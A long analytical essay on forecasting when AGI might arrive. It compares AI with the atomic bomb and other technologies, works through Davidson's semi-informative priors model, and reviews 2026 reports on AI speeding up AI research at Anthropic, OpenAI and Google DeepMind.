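The largest entry is 7,000 years, for nuclear weapons, and a rough calculation comes fairly close to it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, counting the weight of the whole bomb. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more doublings, or 5,600 years at the old pace. This assumes that explosives improve by a steady percentage. If they improved by a steady amount each century instead, the same jump would equal about three million years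 of progress.

The choice of curve can also make a jump look much smaller. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the largest British warships had been growing faster than exponentially for some time, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits that growth better.

The choice of measure matters even more. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar than ordinary explosives, though it calls the evidence weak. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. If that entire cost is assigned to the three explosions of 1945, it comes to more than $400,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, far more than TNT itself costs. Later bombs were much cheaper because the factories already existed. The first transatlantic telegraph was also worse than older technology on some measures. It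 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after roughly a month.

The survey divides its measures by how closely they track what people want from a technology. Sixteen of the 38 measure a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these had 32 jumps of a century or more, including doubtful cases. Six measure something closer to overall performance, and these had none. A government or an eccentric engineer can push one feature very far by neglecting the others. The Paris Gun threw a shell about 40 kilometres into the air, but it wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

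Some of the jumps were predictable. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, no faster than the best ocean liners of the next few years. Aeroplanes then became steadily faster, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could finally fly far enough and sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record at once. Missiles caused another jump in 1957, because a missile has to move very fast to coast across an ocean. Anyone following the range of aircraft or rockets could have seen these jumps coming. Nobody could have foreseen the atomic bomb from a graph of explosives, because it relied on a physical process that chemists had never used.

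Twelve of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts survey had at least one clear jump of more than a century, and the average rate was about one per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 3 percent chance of such a jump in a 32-year period like 1913 to 1945. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But most of the jumps happened after 1800, so an average that goes back to ancient Egypt may be too low for the modern world. The survey also included two measures of AI, the error rate of image-recognition programs and the strength of chess programs. Neither had a jump of even ten years, though the image-recognition data covered only two years before AlexNet.

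These frequencies are some evidence of how much warning people get, but they reveal little about how long a technology takes to mature. Nuclear weapons made the largest jump in the table after physicists had made almost no progress toward building one for a quarter of a century.

### A forecast from very little information

Both surveys look back from a technology that already exists, but for AGI the open question is when anyone will build it. Davidson (2021) estimated this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defines AGI so that it must also cost no more than a human doing the same work.

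Davidson's method is a very pure outside view. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

A simple rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace overestimates the chance of building AGI soon, even after decades of failure. Laplace asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has always risen before. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the share of successes. By 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036. But applied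 when the field began at Dartmouth in 1956, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious projects almost never succeed that fast, and starting with such high estimates makes the estimates 64 years later too high as well.

Davidson therefore kept the imaginary observations but chose them more carefully. His model has four inputs.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. His preferred value is 1 in 300, as if researchers had made 300 attempts before 1956 and one had worked. Each year of failure since then adds one attempt, so by 2020 the chance of success in the next year had fallen to 1 in 364.

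The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. One success in 300 attempts and ten in 3,000 both give a starting estimate of 1 in 300, but 64 failures lower the second estimate much less, to about 1 in 306. Davidson preferred a value between half a success and one, because with ten, a century of failure would barely lower the estimate, and with a tenth of one, the estimate would fall too quickly.

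The start date determines which years count as failed attempts to build AGI. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, when a machine with roughly the computing power of a brain first became affordable. One could even argue for starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year since then as a failed attempt would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 percent. Davidson thinks most of those years should count for very little, because technology changed so slowly in ancient times. When he weighted years by the pace of technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 were equivalent to only 139 modern ones, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 3 percent.

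Finally, the forecaster has to define a trial, which could be a calendar year or a given increase in research or computing power.

With one virtual success, the calculation is short. Call the first-trial probability p. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n). Multiplying these chances together for the next m trials, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

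chance of success within m trials = 1 − (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n + m − 1)

For a 2020 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, 1/p is 300, n is 64 and m is 16. The chance of no AGI in those 16 years is 363/379, or 95.8 percent, so the chance of AGI is 4.2 percent. The table shows how much this depends on p.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12% |
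| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson drew on four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | What he took from it | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300, optimistically 1 in 50 |
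| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than one should arrive every twenty years | Below 1 in 100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 of the unsolved ones fell each year | About 1 in 170 |

The best data concern mathematical conjectures, but Davidson considered these the least relevant because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He considered the first class the most relevant, but its eleven examples are all successes. He tried to correct for this by assuming that a field like AI has only a 25 percent chance of reaching its goal within a century, which gave him 1 in 300. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either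 direction.

The house-builders had the same difficulty in choosing between owner-built houses and houses in New England, but it is worse for AGI because hardly anything closely resembles it. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the model, also says that the choice of reference classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. Davidson's formula still requires people to judge which precedents matter, but it shows what each judgement implies, so two people who disagree about 2036 can find out whether they disagree about the difficulty of AGI or about something else.

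Under this formula, 64 years of failure reduced the annual chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. That drop is too small to support the common argument that AI researchers have failed for so long that success must be far off. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at well under 1 percent couldn't have based that estimate on the record of failure. They must have thought, before anyone tried, that AGI would probably take many centuries, or else have had evidence that the model leaves out.

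### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people than one in 1956, so Davidson's second version of the model defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in all the AI research ever done. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year, while American research as a whole had long grown by 4.3 percent a year. At those rates, one year of AI research adds about as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With these numbers, the formula gives 40/498, or 8 percent, twice the earlier figure.

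A third version counts 1 percent increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, and it gave an estimate of about 15 percent. This version required a forecast of spending, and Davidson gave roughly equal weight to the most expensive training run by 2036 costing $100 million or $100 billion. He called the lower figure conservative, and OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

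Davidson then combined the three versions. For his central estimate, he gave each a weight of 30 percent and assigned the remaining 10 percent to AGI being impossible. He also made a low and a high estimate by choosing values for several inputs that all moved the result in the same direction.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

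He added that readers who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the central figure for 2036 to 4.6 percent.

### Are there really trials?

It seems odd to count 1957 as an attempt to build AGI with a 1 in 300 chance of success, since nobody then was in a position to build it. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that determines all the later ones, and concluded that the method was useless.

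Davidson had expected this objection. He agreed that research isn't a series of independent attempts and that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. So he built a variant in which researchers must solve several separate problems before they have AGI, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25 percent, so the probability removed from the early decades moves to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two problems and 6.9 percent with a hundred. This result assumes we don't know how many of the problems researchers have already solved. If we knew that three hard, unrelated problems were still unsolved in 2020, the chance would be much lower.

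Davidson's other reply is that one can drop the trials altogether. The formula describes a curve, and setting the first-trial probability at 1 in 300 means giving AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within 100 years of the start of research, 50 percent within about 300 and 67 percent within 600. A person can judge whether those numbers are reasonable without believing in trials. He argued that other curves with the same general features would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

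This adequately answers the complaint that the trials are fictional, but it does not show that 25 percent in a century is the right starting point. That assumption is hard to defend, and the forecast depends on it more than on anything else. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), an academic review of the draft, begins by criticizing mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. The draft's key assumption is at least easy to find.

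### Testing the formula on the bomb

Davidson hoped that someone would test his method on the past by listing what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how the method's forecasts would have turned out. The atomic bomb shows how the formula behaves, though a single case can't replace such a test. In 1913 there were no failures to count, so n is 0, and m is the 32 years to 1945. If p is 1 in 300, the chance of a bomb by 1945 is 1 − 299/331, or about 10 percent. If p is 1 in 50, it is about 40 percent. The table adds two later starting points, Szilard's idea of a chain reaction and the first year after the discovery of fission.

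| Start | Years to 1945 | p = 1 in 300 | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 32 | 10% | 24% | 40% |
| 1933 | 12 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 1939 | 6 | 2% | 6% | 11% |

A 10 percent forecast can be reasonable even if the event then happens. If the forecast was right, about one in ten comparable goals should be reached that quickly. Testing whether it was too low would require looking at other comparable goals, including those nobody has reached yet. The 1 in 300 figure is also doubtful for 1913, since Davidson chose it for a goal that a whole scientific field was pursuing, and no field was trying to build a bomb before 1939.

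The more serious problem is that the formula counts failed years and ignores all other evidence. Suppose a forecaster started counting in 1913 with p at 1 in 300. At the end of 1938, after 25 years of failure, the formula gives a 2.1 percent chance of a bomb by 1945, whether or not Hahn and Strassmann have just found barium in their uranium. Any physicist who heard that news had good reason to raise the estimate.

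Counting effort instead of years helps somewhat. American spending on the bomb went from the first grant of $6,000 to about $2 billion, which is more than 18 doublings. In an ordinary field growing at 4.3 percent a year, that much growth takes about 300 years, and 300 trials at 1 in 300 give a chance of about 50 percent. This overstates the chance, because physicists had already done a great deal of nuclear research before the grant. If that earlier work was worth $2 million, say, the spending doubled only ten times and the chance falls to about 35 percent. Either figure is far above 2 percent. But a forecaster in early 1939 would have had to predict the spending, which came only because people had learned about fission and believed the calculations that followed.

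The same thing has happened with AI since Davidson wrote. In the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2 percent at the end of 2020. Six more years without AGI lower it to 2.6 percent at the end of 2026, because only ten years remain. Recent forecasts that take account of what AI systems can now do are far higher. Davidson meant his number as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence, and he wrote that the more they trusted the evidence, the less they should rely on his number.

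## The case that AI will not keep to earlier timetables

Davidson deliberately ignored everything people know about today's AI systems when he estimated a 2.6 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Those who expect AI to mature faster than earlier technologies think that what he left out matters far more than the base rate. They argue that direct evidence about a technology is worth more than a comparison with another technology. They also argue that people had to improve and install every earlier technology, whereas AI may do part of that work itself.

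### What the masses of atoms showed

The usual example of direct evidence comes from nuclear physics. In the 1920s, the masses of atoms were a better guide to how powerful bombs might become than the history of explosives, which had taken roughly 500 years to double in power for a given weight. By the late 1920s, Francis Aston in Cambridge had measured many of these masses precisely enough to show that the heaviest nuclei weigh slightly more per particle than medium-sized ones. Since mass is equivalent to energy, splitting a heavy nucleus into medium-sized ones would release the difference as energy.

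When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces weigh less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of the mass of a proton, which accounts for the 200 million electronvolts that each fission releases. A chemical explosive gets its energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, at a few electronvolts per bond. A molecule of TNT weighs almost as much as a uranium atom but releases only about 10 electronvolts, so uranium can release about 20 million times as much energy per gram. At one doubling every 500 years, explosives would have needed about 12,000 years to improve that much.

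Aston's measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy nuclear reactions could release, but not how or when people would be able to release it. For about ten years nobody could use his figures because nobody knew how to split a heavy nucleus. Szilard did search the published masses for a method, and an error in them led him to beryllium. The same measurements showed that fusing hydrogen into helium would release about eight times as much energy per gram as splitting uranium. Yet the first hydrogen bomb came seven years after the first uranium bomb, and engineers were still working on fusion power stations in 2026.

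There is similar evidence about how much AI can improve. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and today's chips use far more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, says that by some measures language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. These are good reasons to doubt that AI is close to any natural limit, but like Aston's masses, they don't show when someone will find out how to make the remaining improvements.

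### A new machine or a new worker

The second argument is that AI could transform industry faster than steam engines and factory motors did, which took generations. People did all the work of redesigning the engines and rebuilding the factories, so the pace depended on how many skilled people were available and how fast they learned. AI would be less limited by this if it could supply the skilled labour for its own installation.

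One version of the reply compares AI to an immigrant rather than to a new kind of machine. Economies take decades to adapt to a new kind of machine, but an educated and enterprising immigrant can be useful within months or even weeks, because such a person works out what needs doing without waiting for someone to redesign the office. Sceptics object that few immigrants get a senior job that quickly, and that doing odd jobs is very different from changing how a firm works. The comparison also assumes a kind of AI that did not exist when people began to make it, and one of those people thought in 2024 that such AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

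Another version of the argument uses economists' distinction between complements and substitutes. A complement makes workers more productive, and a substitute does their job. Suppose a translation agency has ten translators who each produce 2,000 words a day. If it buys a program that doubles a translator's speed, output rises from 20,000 words a day to 40,000, but only as fast as the ten translators learn to use the program. If it buys a program that translates by itself at a person's speed, it can run a hundred copies the next morning and produce 200,000 words a day. But if clients insist that a person check every page, and each of the ten can check 10,000 words a day, output stops at 100,000 words a day however many copies the agency runs. So even when most of a job is automated, the work left to people can limit the pace.

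A technology that complements human work can also become a substitute for it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he championed teams of one person and one computer, and he maintained until at least 2017 that such a team could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the essay, the person was no longer adding anything by about 2013.

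Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to the computer's speed. They argue that in many other areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to that limit. The essay's counterexample is predicting a protein's shape, where accuracy was stuck at about 40 percent until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. This is a good counterexample for problems with a definite answer that someone can check, but it is less useful for jobs like deciding which product to launch, where nobody knows how close people are to the limit.

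### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse take the idea of substitution furthest. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it does ten times as much as the year before. The table shows what happens if AI starts out doing 1 percent as much research as people do, and includes a slower case in which AI's effort grows fivefold a year.

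| Year | Human effort | Human and AI effort, AI growing 5-fold | Human and AI effort, AI growing 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 104 | 109 | 129 |
| 2 | 108 | 133 | 733 |
| 3 | 112 | 237 | about 15,700 |
| 4 | 117 | 742 | about 391,000 |

Even in the fast case, AI adds only a quarter to the total in the first year but does nearly all the research two years later, so anyone who judged it by year 1 would badly underestimate year 3. But the table assumes that AI can do every part of a researcher's thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably be able to do this within two decades, and possibly well within one.

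Ten times the research would not produce ten times the progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers grow. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative case, AI has already matched human researchers, the computing power used for training has stopped growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI would also improve its own software at an accelerating rate.

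The margin is so wide that the exact growth rates hardly matter. The doubtful assumption is that more thinking can make up for a shortage of the other things research needs, such as laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time. If these run short, extra thinking adds little. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this problem and reply that AI could design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations, and that fast progress in fields like mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. Progress in those fields may keep the average rate high, but patients would still have to wait for drug trials to finish.

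They illustrate the idea by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that the Manhattan Project takes about three months. More thinking would have helped with the real bomb, because Peierls's formula for critical mass was in print for months before anyone put the right numbers into it. But Segrè found the problem with plutonium only once he had samples from a reactor, and Oak Ridge had to run enormous machines for many months to separate enough uranium. Finishing the project in three months would therefore have required much faster industrial production as well as much faster research.

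### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI research is an obvious place to look for AI improving itself, because much of the work is programming and the researchers build the tools they use. The best outside assessment of this so far came in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examining its data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

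METR relied partly on an index that combines many tests of ability, and the result depends on the models and methods used. The figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
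| METR's figure, with those models | 1.9 times |
| METR's figure, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in more open-ended work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

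Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls. Users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals would be compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because a programmer who finishes twelve times as much code may still have to wait for an experiment to run. AI had doubled Anthropic's pace while still mostly complementing its researchers rather than replacing them.

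Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic found too much missing from the public version, and that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

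OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows rapid but uneven progress. It estimates that between March and October the company's AI agents went from completing 23 percent to 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

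Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, came to a different conclusion in October. It found no significant acceleration of the company's research as a whole, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed work from a person. The company's index of model ability had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent faster rise was not statistically significant. So the data can't rule out that the rate of progress stayed the same, or that it sped up by an amount at the low end of METR's range. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

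Google's leaders sounded more confident than its report. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said the same week that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that such self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models' abilities (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may have been drawing on newer results than the October report's. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, especially when the company is competing to look advanced.

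### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group changed its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly.

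The large change in forecasts came five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They use the term for AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

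These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate. Suppose that in November 2026 a superhuman AI researcher was still three years away at the old pace. It would arrive in early 2029 if progress continued at 1.3 times that pace, in spring 2028 at twice the pace, and in November 2027 at three times the pace. METR considered all three speeds plausible. Each date would come sooner if AI's help kept increasing, or later if some obstacle appeared. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the forecasts needed to shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

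Such forecasts are far above the base rate. To raise Davidson's 2.6 percent to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. AI systems that write most of a laboratory's code and do hours of research on their own could well be evidence that strong, since few people who thought AGI was a century away expected to see them in 2026. The evidence for 2027 is much weaker, because it depends heavily on how fast one company has progressed in a single year.

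### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all the evidence of faster research and still expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because they think the slowest steps, such as changing institutions, come after the research. They point out that machine learning has increasingly taken over choosing what social media users see, but companies still needed about a million lines of other code to turn it into a product.

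*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI now writes much of that other code too, including about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. This obstacle was outside the AI model, but it was still work that AI could learn to do. The essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow institutions, but argues that this is a fact about institutions and does not make AI an ordinary technology. Even so, a delay caused by institutions still affects when AI will mature.

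How long the delay lasts depends on how much of it is work that AI can speed up. The bank in the earlier example needed one year for the AI method, one for the product, and eight for itself and its regulators to change their rules. Suppose six of those eight years are spent on drafting, testing and retraining, and two on consultations and votes. If AI makes all the work ten times faster but doesn't shorten the consultations and votes, the total falls from ten years to 2.8. If only two of the eight years are work and six are consultations and votes, the total falls only to 6.4.

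The approval of a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States shows both kinds of delay. As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. A rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance may have caused part of the delay. AI could have helped the agency's staff read the data faster, but shortening the notice period would have required changing the rule.

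## Whether the bomb's timetable fits a general-purpose technology

The delays that hold up a new vaccine or a new kind of factory hardly affected the atomic bomb. It had one customer, the United States government, which paid for the factories and dropped two bombs within a month of the first test. No regulator had to approve the bomb, and it never had to earn back its cost. That makes it an odd precedent for a technology that is supposed to spread through a whole economy. The 32-year span from 1913 to 1945 also depends on which events are chosen as the start and end.

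### Starting and stopping the clock

The table gives the number of years from four possible beginnings of nuclear technology to three possible ends. The first nuclear power station to supply a grid, a small Soviet one at Obninsk, started up in 1954. Britain's much larger Calder Hall followed in 1956.

| Counting from | To the Chicago pile (1942) | To the bomb (1945) | To nuclear power on a grid (1954) |
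|---|---|---|---|
| 1896, radioactivity | 46 | 49 | 58 |
| 1913, Wells writes his novel | 29 | 32 | 41 |
| 1933, Szilard's chain reaction | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 1938, fission | 4 | 7 | 16 |

So it is accurate to say that nuclear technology took 4 years or that it took 58. Measured from Wells's novel to wide use, which France reached in 1980 by Gross and colleagues' standard, it took 67 years.

The start date for AI is just as unsettled. The next table shows when AGI would arrive if it took as long as the bomb did, counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, or from the introduction of AlexNet (2012), the transformer (2017) or ChatGPT (2022). The transformer is the network design behind today's language models.

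| AI's clock starts in | 32 years, as from Wells's novel | 12 years, as from Szilard's idea | 7 years, as from fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1988 | 1968 | 1963 |
| 2012 | 2044 | 2024 | 2019 |
| 2017 | 2049 | 2029 | 2024 |
| 2022 | 2054 | 2034 | 2029 |

Applying the bomb's 32-year timetable to AI gives dates for AGI up to 66 years apart, depending on the starting year. The earliest date, 1988, is plainly wrong. Nobody was close to AGI then, and the best-known AI products were expert systems, which applied rules that people had typed in.

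None of the four starting points is much like 1913, when the bomb was only a novelist's idea. The nearest equivalent for AI may be Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920. Adding the bomb's 32 years to that date gives 1952, before AI research had a name.

If AlexNet or the transformer was AI's version of fission, the last column applies, and AGI should have arrived in 2019 or 2024. A forecaster who saves the comparison by dating AI's fission to 2022, or by saying it hasn't happened yet, is picking a start date to suit the answer. Physicists also saw almost at once that fission might make a bomb possible, whereas "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, and people still disagree about how capable transformers can become.

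### One customer or many

The end date of the bomb's development is clear because its makers had a simple test of success. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives reasons to doubt that a similar crash effort could solve US energy problems. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one goal and one customer, the government, which worried little about the environment. New energy technology has to be clean and reliable, and private buyers have to be willing to pay its price. In 2008 dollars, the government spent about $22 billion on the Manhattan Project and $118 billion on energy research between 1974 and 2008, and most people consider the energy research less successful.

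The history of reactors after the war fits this explanation. The US Navy, which cared more about staying under water than about the price of power, had a nuclear submarine at sea by January 1955. Calder Hall fed the British grid, but its main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Utilities had to compare reactors with coal and gas, and for a while nuclear capacity grew quickly, from under 1 gigawatt worldwide in 1960 to about 100 in the late 1970s and about 300 in the late 1980s.

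Then growth nearly stopped, and in 2024 the total was still below 400 gigawatts. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5 percent in 1996 and had fallen to about 9 percent by 2024. Reactors generated somewhat more electricity in 2024 than in 1996, but total generation more than doubled.

One reason is that reactors became more expensive instead of cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, American reactors completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much to build as those completed around 1970. Safety rules changed during construction, projects ran late, and interest accumulated on the loans. France did better. After the 1973 oil crisis, its state-owned utility ordered dozens of reactors of a few standard designs, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. French costs rose too, but the utility, as the only buyer, kept ordering.

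### Is nuclear technology general-purpose?

To call nuclear technology general-purpose, one has to define it broadly. Besides making electricity, people use nuclear reactions and radioactive materials to treat cancer, sterilise syringes, date old bones, detect smoke and power spacecraft. These uses make Ruttan's inclusion of nuclear power among the general-purpose technologies look more reasonable. Nuclear electricity also reaches every part of the economy.

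But that reach belongs to electricity, which coal can also supply. The medical and industrial uses are valuable, but each is fairly small, and they have not reorganised the industries that adopted them. The rising cost of reactors is stronger evidence against calling nuclear technology general-purpose, since one of the three tests is steady improvement. On balance, it seems to have two very important uses and many minor ones.

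AI has a much stronger claim to being a general-purpose technology. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) that it is hard to think of a goal AI could not help with, whereas a bomb can only destroy. If that is right, the bomb's timetable is at most a guide to how soon AI's first fully working system might arrive, and the comparison with electricity should use the same stage. Michael Faraday generated a current with a moving magnet in 1831, and the first public generating stations opened about fifty years later. Counted from the discovery of fission, the bomb was still much faster, which leaves the question of how much of its speed came from the effort behind it.

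### What the Manhattan Project cost

The figures in the table come from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), in which the historian Alex Wellerstein breaks down the project's spending to the end of 1945.

| Where the money went | Million dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
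| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Los Alamos, the focus of most accounts of the project, took 4% of the money. Nearly three-quarters went on building plants and other one-off costs. Wellerstein argues that this makes the bomb more an industrial project than a research project, and that the Germans failed mainly because they never reached the stage of an industrial programme.

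The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project under General Leslie Groves. When he had to choose between several methods, he usually paid for all of them. The heavy water plants were a precaution in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford reactors. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the magnetic separation plant 15,000 tons of silver. An early estimate put the cost for 1942 to 1944 at $148 million, but the project actually cost about $1.3 billion in those years. Congressional leaders knew almost nothing about the project, and in February 1944 they gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check".

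The project also needed a large workforce. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report showing that employment reached 125,310 in June 1944. Many workers quit or were fired, and the Hanford construction force lost a fifth of its workers in an average month. Because of this turnover, about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

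The project still took a modest share of the American economy. Spending peaked at $939 million in 1944, about 0.4 percent of national output. The Congressional Research Service gives the same share but names 1946 as the peak year, which must be a mistake, since the project spent less than a third as much that year. Barak puts the cost at almost 1 percent of output, but he divides several years of spending by a single year's output. The country spent much more on ordinary weapons. Tanks alone cost about three times as much as the bomb, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

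### What AI costs

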